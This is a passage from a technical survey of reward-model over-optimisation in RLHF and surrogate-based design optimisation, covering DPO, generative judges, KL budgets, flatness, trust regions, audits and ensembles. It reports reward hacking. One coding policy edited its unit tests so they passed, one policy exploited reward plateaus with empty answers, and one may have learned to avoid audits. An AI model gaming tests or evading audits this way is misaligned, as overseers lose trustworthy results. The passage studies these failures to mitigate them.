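Rafailov and colleagues found that such methods over-optimise too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. When $\beta$ allowed a large divergence, the best results usually came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model did worst, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

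Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and then a fall as $d$ increases than for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start. In the data, A and B are compared twice, and each wins once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.01 each and C 0.98, even though the data contain no judgement of C. In small simulations, all three methods shifted probability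 to sequences that the data didn't cover.

### Reward models that reason first

A newer kind of reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning about them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared these two approaches for creative writing. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters using votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. This model labelled the training data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

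At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by the direct-answer judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The lead averaged 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. One policy fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 that another reached with an untrained version of the same judge.

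Further training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training: one used reinforcement learning and the other supervised training. The gold model also answers directly, so it may share the preferences of judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's highest-rated policy began with the same line. A human reader might well rate such a policy lower than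 the gold model did.

### How large a divergence is safe?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

No single budget suits every case. In a test of five values of $\beta$, Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold rating with the weakest penalty, so a tighter budget would only have reduced the gain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the opposite for a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, even though the KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer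 and full of legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

One reason is that divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change affects quality. Rewording answers can produce a large divergence without making them worse, while a single recurring flaw can make them worse with little divergence. The right divergence budget also depends on the optimiser. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n before reaching its peak, so a budget based on one method would be wrong for the other.

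Researchers also report divergence in different units. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the average per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the best-of-n formula applies to the whole answer. A divergence of 0.007 per token would add up to 3.5 over 500 tokens.

### A reward model that overpaid apologies

Huang and colleagues describe a simple case of over-optimisation. While learning from comparisons, a reward model developed a tendency to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy kept apologising because this raised its reward, until the training collapsed. They give no figures, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common or how large the problem is.

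A bonus in the learned reward can make a rare habit common. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers contain an apology, that an apology adds 0.5 to the score, and that answers with and without one otherwise score the same. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an apology by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, so apologies appear in 60% of answers. If the bonus were 1, they would appear in 99.6%.

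The reward model already gave apologies this bonus before training began, but it did little harm while apologies were rare. The harm could therefore grow without the reward model's error growing. Extrapolation errors can add to the problem as the policy changes, so Huang and colleagues propose updating the reward model during training.

### Flawed tests and flawed goals

A policy can also exploit a reward that contains no learned error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" broadly, to cover the exploitation of learned reward models, AI judges and hand-written checks such as unit tests (short programs that check whether code works). *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an example from the training of OpenAI's o3-mini models on coding tasks, where the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests. The policy learned to edit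 the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. With a stricter grader that penalised such editing, the policy didn't cheat.

The weak grader made no prediction, so it had no prediction error. It correctly reported that the tests had passed. The fault was in the choice of what to measure. For a learned reward model, both kinds of fault can be present:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{intended} = (\text{proxy} - \text{labelled}) + (\text{labelled} - \text{intended})$$

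Here "labelled" quality is what the labels express, and "intended" quality is what the developer wants. The difference between predicted and labelled quality is prediction error, which more comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce. The difference between labelled and intended quality remains even if the reward model predicts the labels perfectly. Experiments with a gold model measure only prediction error, because the gold model's scores are the truth by definition.

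It isn't always obvious whether a reward model's error comes from bad labels or bad prediction. A reward model might score apologetic answers too highly because the people who compared the answers favoured them, in which case it predicts bad labels accurately. It might also do so because apologies happened to appear in good answers, which is a prediction error. The policy would behave the same way in either case, but more comparisons from the same people would help only with the prediction error.

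### How far the comparison with design surrogates holds

Over-optimisation has the same causes in an airfoil surrogate and a reward model. Each has a fixed error after training, and the optimiser favours candidates that this error makes look better than they are. The optimiser's curse and extrapolation error therefore affect both. The straight-line surrogate in the earlier example produced the same hump as Gao and colleagues' curves.

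The idea of artificial minima applies less well to learned reward models. Artificial minima depend on slopes, which best-of-n doesn't use, and reinforcement learning follows slopes only in the parameters that control the probabilities of answers. As a function of those probabilities, the average score is linear and the KL penalty is convex, so their sum has a single minimum however jagged the reward model's errors are. Training can still stall, because the parameters determine the probabilities in a complicated way and the policy may rarely sample the best answers.

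The two failures therefore call for different responses. A larger step or a new starting point may help a search that has stopped too soon in an artificial minimum, but further optimisation makes a policy worse once it is past its peak. The surrogate's value may help to tell the two failures apart, since it stops improving at an artificial minimum but continues to improve during over-optimisation.

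The optimisers also produce different things. An engineer usually wants one design, so only the error at that design affects the result. A policy produces a distribution of answers, and an overrated answer does harm in proportion to its probability. It therefore makes sense to limit a policy's divergence from the starting policy. A policy that always returns the same answer $y$ has a divergence of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is 13.8 if the starting policy gives that answer once in a million attempts, so a limit of 5 would rule it out. A design search often has no starting distribution, so engineers instead limit how far the design variables can move, as a trust region does.

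Checking the result is also harder for reward models. An engineer can simulate the final airfoil and find the true value of its objective to within the accuracy of the simulation. A chatbot's developer has to ask people, who disagree with one another and may prefer answers that only look good. The experiments described here used a gold model or GPT-4 instead of people, so their curves show how far one model's evaluations depart from another's. Quality as judged by people could peak earlier or later.

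## When flatness harms and when it protects

Flat regions of the true objective hold more artificial minima. Several methods try to prevent exploitation by flattening the surrogate or the policy's training objective, which is compatible with this because they leave the true objective unchanged. Smoothing a surrogate can remove the ripples that create artificial minima, but it can't correct a surrogate that is smooth and wrong.

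### Four things that can be flat

The true objective is flat where its slope, $\|\nabla f(x)\|$, is small. For example, the bowl $f(x) = 0.05x^2$ has a slope of 0.1 at $x = 1$.

The surrogate's score is flat across inputs where small changes to the input can't make it much worse. For changes of size up to $\rho$, the measure is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\hat f_\theta(x+\delta)-\hat f_\theta(x)$$

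Suppose the true objective is flat and the surrogate is $0.01\sin(200x)$. Moving 0.016 away from a trough of the surrogate raises the surrogate's value by 0.02, while the true objective stays the same.

The surrogate's prediction is flat across its own weights $\theta$ if small changes to the weights barely affect the average prediction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f_{\theta+\delta}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f_\theta(x)]\,\right|$$

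A surrogate that returns the number $\theta$ for every input is flat across inputs but not across its weights, because raising $\theta$ by 0.05 raises its average prediction by 0.05.

Finally, the expected reward $J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[r(y)]$ of a policy with weights $\phi$ is flat across those weights where $\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|$ is small. For example, a policy with one weight and two possible answers might give the better answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. The slope of $J$ is then $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two rewards. At $p = 1/2$, a reward difference of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, and a difference of 0.01 gives 0.0025.

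### Two errors that favour opposite shapes

Engineers often prefer a flat optimum because the finished product rarely matches the design exactly. Guenther, Lee and Gray, in *Finding and Choosing Among Multiple Optima*, give the example of a recipe, which should still produce a good dish if the cook measures carelessly. They apply the idea to wells that keep contaminated groundwater out of a river, where the drilling may be slightly off and the water pressure may differ from the prediction.

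The sharp bowl $50x^2$ has a lower minimum than the gentle bowl $0.1 + x^2$. But if the finished $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.1 of the target, $x = 0$, the sharp bowl averages 0.167 and the gentle one 0.103.

As in the earlier example of four bowls, an error in the surrogate's slope does more harm on the gentle bowl than on the sharp one. A slope error of 0.2 leaves the chosen design up to 0.0002 above the true minimum on the sharp bowl and up to 0.01 above it on the gentle one. Although a flat optimum makes a design more tolerant of manufacturing errors, it also makes the search for that design more sensitive to surrogate errors.

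Guenther and colleagues largely avoid the second problem. They use a surrogate to choose promising starting points, but run each local search on the simulation itself. They then choose among the minima they find based on both robustness and how low the value is.

The same preference exists in reinforcement learning. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a policy's expected reward stays the same under small changes to its weights, it also stays the same under small disturbances to its actions. In their illustration, an ordinary policy steers through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while one trained for a flat optimum keeps a safer distance. They link flatness to robustness against errors in the reward itself through an informal argument and simulations, not a proof.

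### Steep reward models for images

Because pixels vary continuously, developers of image generators can pass the gradient of a reward model's score back through the image to the generator's weights. Ripples in the score can therefore push training in the wrong direction, much as they do in an airfoil search.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, blame sharp reward models for images that score well but look bad. One can justify this if tiny changes to an image barely affect how much people like it. Suppose the true slope is at most $L$. Then

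$$\|\nabla e(x)\| \;\ge\; \|\nabla \hat f(x)\| - L$$

so a surrogate slope of 3 where the true slope is at most 0.5 means a slope error of at least 2.5. This argument for smoothing the surrogate depends on the true objective being fairly flat. Where small changes really do matter, smoothing would also remove useful information.

Their method, RSA-FT, replaces each score with the worst score nearby:

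$$\hat f_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\hat f(x+\delta)$$

For the ripple $0.01\sin(200x)$ with $\rho = 0.016$, every point is within $\rho$ of a crest, so the smoothed score is 0.01 everywhere and the artificial minima disappear. In practice, Kim and Sim estimate the worst score with a single gradient step, which removes the minima only approximately. They also perturb the generator's weights in a similar way.

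The largest gain came with the training method AlignProp. On one benchmark, AlignProp alone raised the score it was optimising from 23.57 to 24.93, but the score from PickScore, a separate reward model, fell from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding RSA-FT raised the two scores to 32.02 and 21.53. Gains with other training methods were mostly much smaller. A study with 17 human raters supported RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

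The optimised score rose, although a method that only removed overrated images might be expected to lower it. The rise could mean that ripples had been blocking the search and that it reached better scores once they were gone. But Kim and Sim didn't check whether the original runs had stopped at local minima, and they tuned the size of their disturbance without retuning the baseline methods.

The evidence that sharpness causes bad images is also indirect. During one training run, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, another reward model. Many things change together during training, so these correlations could arise even if sharpness did no harm.

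*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for similar flaws. Its generators turn random noise into an image through a series of steps, and reinforcement learning made each step 5% to 15% larger. This raised contrast and over-sharpened edges. A penalty on larger steps improved the images while largely preserving their reward, without smoothing the reward model. Kim and Sim studied different training methods, so each explanation may be right in its own setting.

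### High plateaus for invalid reasoning

If a surrogate overrates every input in a wide region by the same amount, its slopes there are correct, but the inflated scores will still draw the optimiser to the region. Replacing each input's score with the worst score nearby doesn't remove the overestimate in the middle of the region.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, report plateaus of this kind in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They found wide regions in which invalid mathematical reasoning kept a high reward after small changes. In one model, the volume under the reward surface was 2.2 times as large around overrated inputs as around random ones. But volume depends on height as well as width, so this ratio doesn't measure flatness alone.

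Policies trained on these reward models earned high rewards for mostly wrong answers. With one model, the reward on competition problems rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. Rewording the answers without changing their mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward on new problems. With the other, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy learned to write only an opening sentence with no mathematics, so there was no wrong step to penalise. Once every answer gets the maximum score, there are no differences in reward to move the policy away from this behaviour.

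The policy was a small model that could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had little accuracy to lose. Tiwari and colleagues also mapped the plateaus separately from the training runs, so they don't show that the trained policies ended up on those plateaus.

### Predictions that barely depend on the weights

Dao and colleagues try to make a surrogate's average prediction flat across its own weights. They reason that if some small change to the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function, and no such change affects the predictions much, the surrogate must already be close to the truth. For small changes, their measure is approximately

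$$\rho\,\left\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f_\theta(x)]\right\|$$

Training fits the data while keeping this quantity below a threshold. With the paper's settings of $\rho = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.1, the gradient's length can be at most 2.

They added this constraint to 11 offline optimisers on four design tasks. The score of the best of 128 proposed designs improved in 35 of the 44 cases, got worse in four and stayed the same in five. The average improvement was 0.019 and the largest was 0.096. Many gains were smaller than the spread between runs. For example, plain gradient search on a robot-design task improved from 0.303 to 0.320, with a standard deviation of 0.027 before and 0.044 after.

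The constraint beat three other methods of regularising the surrogate in seven of eight comparisons. One of those methods was sharpness-aware minimisation, which flattens the training loss across the weights instead of flattening the prediction. But too strict a threshold made the designs worse because the surrogate no longer fitted the data well.

The reasoning behind the method has two weak points. An engineer can't know whether a small change to the weights would make the surrogate match the true function. The measure also averages predictions before comparing them, so changes in opposite directions cancel. For the surrogate $\theta x$ with inputs that average zero, the measure is zero for every $\theta$, however wrong the individual predictions are. The benchmark gains are therefore better evidence for the method than the reasoning is.

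### When answers have nearly equal rewards

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* attributes this to low reward variance, where the reward model gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

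The expected reward is then flat across the policy's weights. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power $-1/3$. In the two-answer example, shrinking the reward difference from 1 to 0.01 divides the variance by 10,000. This raises the lower bound by a factor of about 22 and the actual training time by a factor of 100.

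To test this, the researchers built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. Another reward model ranked only 66% of the policy's answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630, and it raised the true reward faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall.

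After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The comparison covers only a few reward models, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which makes accuracy look less useful than it normally is. Low reward variance doesn't hinder best-of-n, which picks the top answer however small its lead.

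Slow progress of this kind can occur without any prediction error. Prediction errors dominate when training magnifies small differences in reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then look much the same as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both sets become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

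If the true rewards are nearly equal, GRPO magnifies mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as a true value plus noise. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors have one of 0.03, only 10% of the variance in the scores is real, but the policy changes as much as it would for a prompt with large differences in quality. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers. It made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

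*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the same effect in image generation an "illusory advantage" and attributes over-optimisation to it. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the answers' rewards differed only by sampling noise with a variance of about $10^{-5}$, and the division scaled that variance up to 1. Sampling noise pushes the policy in random directions that partly cancel, whereas a reward model's fixed errors can keep pushing it the same way. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends excluding prompts with low reward variance.

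### Flat optima across the policy's weights

A flat training objective slows a policy down at the start, but may be a good sign at the end. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the squared length of the gradient during training:

$$\min_\phi\; -J(\phi) + \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

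The gradient is zero at any smooth optimum, so the aim is to steer the policy to an optimum where the gradient also stays small nearby. The argument is that similar answers rarely get very different scores there. If the true reward changes slowly between similar answers, large differences in their scores must be errors, so avoiding regions with such differences keeps the policy where the reward model is more accurate.

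Their proof quantifies the last step. Suppose that similar answers differ by at most 0.1 in true reward, but the reward model scores some pairs of them more than 2 apart. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these differences into preference probabilities of 52.5% and 88.1%. The reward model's average loss must then exceed the best possible loss by at least $2(0.881-0.525)^2 = 0.25$ times the share of such pairs.

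One experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using scores from an AI judge. Accuracy started at 37.5% and fell to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The methods ranked in the same order when a smaller model was trained three times with each.

The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes slowly, and neither assumption fits mathematics well. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A small gradient can also mean that the reward model barely distinguishes between answers. For example, dividing every reward by 100 shrinks the gradient by the same factor without making the rewards more accurate.

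Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour optima that are flat but wrong, and could cause over-optimisation. They hadn't seen this happen and knew of no reward with such optima. The plateaus that Tiwari and colleagues found may be an example, but nobody has tested the penalty on them.

### How closely reward models match the claim about flat regions

The claim is that searches stop at artificial minima in flat regions, but most of the evidence from reward models does not address this. Low reward variance slows training even if the reward model is perfect. The plateaus for invalid reasoning are flat in the surrogate's score, but there is no sign that the true objective is flat there.

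The near-tied answers in GRPO are a closer match because, as in a flat region, the true differences are small enough for errors of ordinary size to decide which way the optimiser moves. But the policy drifts towards overrated answers instead of getting stuck. The example therefore supports the broader principle that an error's effect depends on its size relative to the true differences around it, but it doesn't test the claim about false stopping points.

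Image generators offer the best chance of a direct test because their training can follow the reward model's slopes across images. Researchers could treat one reward model as the truth, train a second to imitate it, and optimise images against the second. They could then check whether searches stop more often where the first model's score is nearly level, and whether following its slope from those points still leads to better images. Kim and Sim measured only the sharpness of the reward model they optimised, so we can't tell from their results whether people's preferences were flat where training went wrong.

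## Methods that limit the exploitation of errors

Better training, such as polishing in flat regions, makes a surrogate's errors smaller, but an optimiser can still exploit those that remain. To limit the harm, an engineer can check the optimiser's steps on the true objective, collect new data where the optimiser has searched, score uncertain candidates lower, or limit how far the optimiser moves. The first two methods require more evaluations of the true objective, while the last two mostly rely on existing data.

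### Trust regions

A trust-region method lets the optimiser use the surrogate only within a radius $\Delta$ of the current point. It finds the step $s$ that gives the lowest surrogate value in that region, evaluates the true objective there, and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{f(x)-f(x+s)}{\hat f(x)-\hat f(x+s)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the surrogate predicted the improvement well, and a negative ratio means the true objective got worse. The optimiser typically accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.1, doubles the radius if it is at least 0.75, and halves the radius if it is below 0.25.

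The straight-line surrogate from the earlier extrapolation example shows how this works. The line falls by 0.98 per unit of $x$ everywhere, but the true objective, $-x + e^{x-5}$, has a minimum of −4 at $x = 5$. Without a trust region, the search ran past this minimum to its limit at $x = 8$. With one, a search that starts at the edge of the data, $x = 2$, goes as follows:

| Candidate $x$ | Radius | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Result |
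|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.94 | Accept, double the radius |
| 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.74 | Accept |
| 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.57 | −0.57 | −0.36 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.16 | Accept, halve the radius |
| 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.20 | −0.51 | Reject, halve the radius |

The search then stays at 5.2, where the true value is −3.979. The line still slopes down to the right, but the true objective now rises in that direction, so every further step fails. Trust-region methods normally avoid this by refitting the surrogate during the search. A parabola through the true values at 4.4, 5.2 and 6.0 has its minimum at 4.92, where the true value is −3.997.

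The convergence theory assumes that the surrogate's slope error falls at least in proportion to the region's radius, so that a small enough step succeeds wherever the true slope isn't zero. Polynomials fitted to well-spread points can meet this condition, but neural networks often don't. In Bian and Xie's tests on balls of different sizes, the slope error shrank more slowly than the radius in 69% of the 39 combinations of test function and number of variables. In such cases, the check on the true objective still rejects bad steps, but the method may stop finding good ones.

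### Assistance and replacement

Bian and Xie also tested how an optimiser should use a neural surrogate. Their basic optimiser estimates the slope from differences between true objective values, which takes $n+1$ evaluations with $n$ design variables. In the "assistance" version described earlier, the optimiser also tries extra steps that follow the surrogate's slope, but keeps only those that pass a test on the true objective. This version solved 84 of the 117 problem instances, compared with 67 for the basic optimiser.

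In the other version, replacement, the optimiser uses the surrogate's slope instead of the estimated one, which saves $n$ evaluations per step. This version solved only 65 instances. Each step still had to lower the true objective, but no step based on the surrogate's slope passed this test, and the optimiser had to go back to estimated slopes hundreds of times. Both versions used the same network, training and basic optimiser.

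The difference comes largely from how much harm a bad surrogate does. Under assistance, a rejected step wastes one evaluation, while an accepted step saves a slope estimate that would have taken $n+1$ evaluations. The extra steps therefore reduce the total number of evaluations if the optimiser accepts more than one in $n+1$ of them, or 11% with eight variables. In the benchmark it accepted 70%. An artificial minimum in the surrogate also does little harm, because it only ends the run of extra steps, and the basic optimiser then continues with slopes estimated from the true objective.

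Bian and Xie found that the surrogate's steps tended to fail when its slope was large compared with the estimated slope. The optimiser accepted 48% of steps in the quarter of iterations where the ratio of the two slopes was lowest and 5% in the quarter where it was highest. But skipping the surrogate when the ratio was high didn't help, because rejected steps took so little computation and some of the skipped steps would have succeeded.

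Help from the network improved a weak optimiser but not a strong one. A trust-region optimiser that fits quadratic surfaces solved 88 instances alone and 86 with the network. Py-BOBYQA, an established package of the same kind, solved 103 without a network.

The inventory simulation mentioned earlier shows that a useless surrogate can take up very little of the simulation budget. The task was to decide when to reorder four products and how much to order, given random demand. The basic optimiser usually made no progress because its slope estimates were too noisy. Averaging ten simulation runs, or replications, for each evaluation lowered the final cost by a median of 10.4, from about 222. Adding the surrogate changed the final cost by a median of 0.0. Over 30 optimisation runs with 60,000 replications in total, the optimiser evaluated only 31 steps from the surrogate and accepted five. Even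 if each evaluation took ten replications, these steps used only about 0.5% of the budget. Replacement, tested without the averaging, beat the basic optimiser in only 5 of 90 runs.

The check has to be reliable. Using one replication instead of ten raised the final cost by 12.7, while a stricter statistical rule for accepting steps made no detectable difference.

### New labels on optimised answers

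A chatbot's developer can't ask people to judge every answer during training, but can collect new comparisons between rounds. In iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, then optimises the policy again. The new data cover the answers that the last round made common, including many that the old reward model overrated.

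*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. With the first reward model, the gold reward collapsed at a KL divergence of around 200 and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

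Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, perhaps only because it used more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first one had, so the source of the new data matters as well as the amount.

Restarting from the original policy in every round gave the best results. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, which limited how much it could change. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already over-optimised.

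### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang and colleagues, who described the reward model that scored apologies too highly, update their reward model at every training step without new labels. The model, R2M, uses the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer. These change as the policy changes, so they carry information that the text alone does not. After each policy update, the researchers treat the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train a small part of R2M on these pairs.

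R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. Updating the reward model in a similar way without the hidden states gave 31.8%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These results suggest that the hidden states contain useful information, but a weakness of the method is that its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives its highest score to an apologetic answer, the next update trains it to favour that answer even more strongly. Huang and colleagues report better final policies but don't measure whether the true reward peaked earlier in training, so the evidence that R2M prevents over-optimisation is indirect.

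### How often to audit

Another option is to check a small share of answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, audited answers at random. An unaudited answer received its proxy reward. An audited one received its gold reward minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$r_{\text{gold}} - F\max(0,\; r_{\text{proxy}} - r_{\text{gold}} - \tau)$$

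Suppose the proxy reward is 2, the gold reward is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The answer's reward is 2 if nobody audits it, but an audit changes it to −4.5 if $F = 5$ or −49.5 if $F = 50$.

Economists have long asked whether frequent small fines deter people better than rare large ones. To test this on language models, Wang and colleagues varied the probability of an audit but kept the product of that probability and the fine $F$ at 1. Each run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on about 307,000 answers. AI judges from an unrelated model family then compared the final policy's answers with the starting policy's.

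| Audits | $F$ | Gold scores used | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 15,400 | About 71% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |
| 5% at random, no fine | 0 | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably because a few enormous fines dominate the updates in which they occur and make training unstable. Frequent audits also put more gold rewards into training, which could help even without fines. The run with no fine suggests that these extra rewards explain only part of the gain, but it used only one audit rate. Quadrupling the audit rate from 5% added very little.

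Targeted audits checked an answer when the main proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. They had the best win rate, but their lead over random audits at 5% was within the margin of error, and the gain per audit was about the same. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to audit 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the rate rose to 8.2% during training as the policy changed and the two proxies disagreed more. A small excess of answers just below the threshold may mean that the policy had begun to learn to avoid audits, which it could not do this way if audits were random.

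Without audits, the gold reward in these experiments mostly levelled off instead of falling. The results therefore show that audits can make optimisation more productive, but they provide less evidence about whether audits prevent over-optimisation in the strict sense.

### Pessimism with ensembles

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Pessimism means scoring an answer lower where the uncertainty is high. With $k$ reward models, two common pessimistic scores are

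$$\min_i r_i(y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r(y) - \lambda\, s(y)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $s$ is a measure of spread, such as the variance or the standard deviation. For a surrogate that the optimiser minimises, the equivalents are the highest prediction and the average plus the spread. Shrinkage aims at an answer's average true value, whereas a pessimistic score is deliberately lower than that.

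In this example, five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

B has a higher average score than A because one model gives B a very high score, but both pessimistic scores rank A above B. If C is a worthless answer that all five models overrate, however, it ranks first under every rule.

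If at least one model's score for an answer is no higher than the true reward, then the minimum score isn't either. If this holds for every answer, a policy's average true reward is at least as high as its average minimum score. The average true reward could still fall during training, but not below the average minimum score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both scores with a gold model and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic score led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher with the ensembles than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation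 but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five language models from scratch and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them chose the best of many answers, reward models built from a different pretrained model scored the chosen answers much lower than those built from the same one.

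Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also led to better answers. On a summarisation task, their best-of-64 answers beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. These ensembles used the plain average. The choice between averaging and pessimism usually made little difference, and the diversity of the members mattered more.

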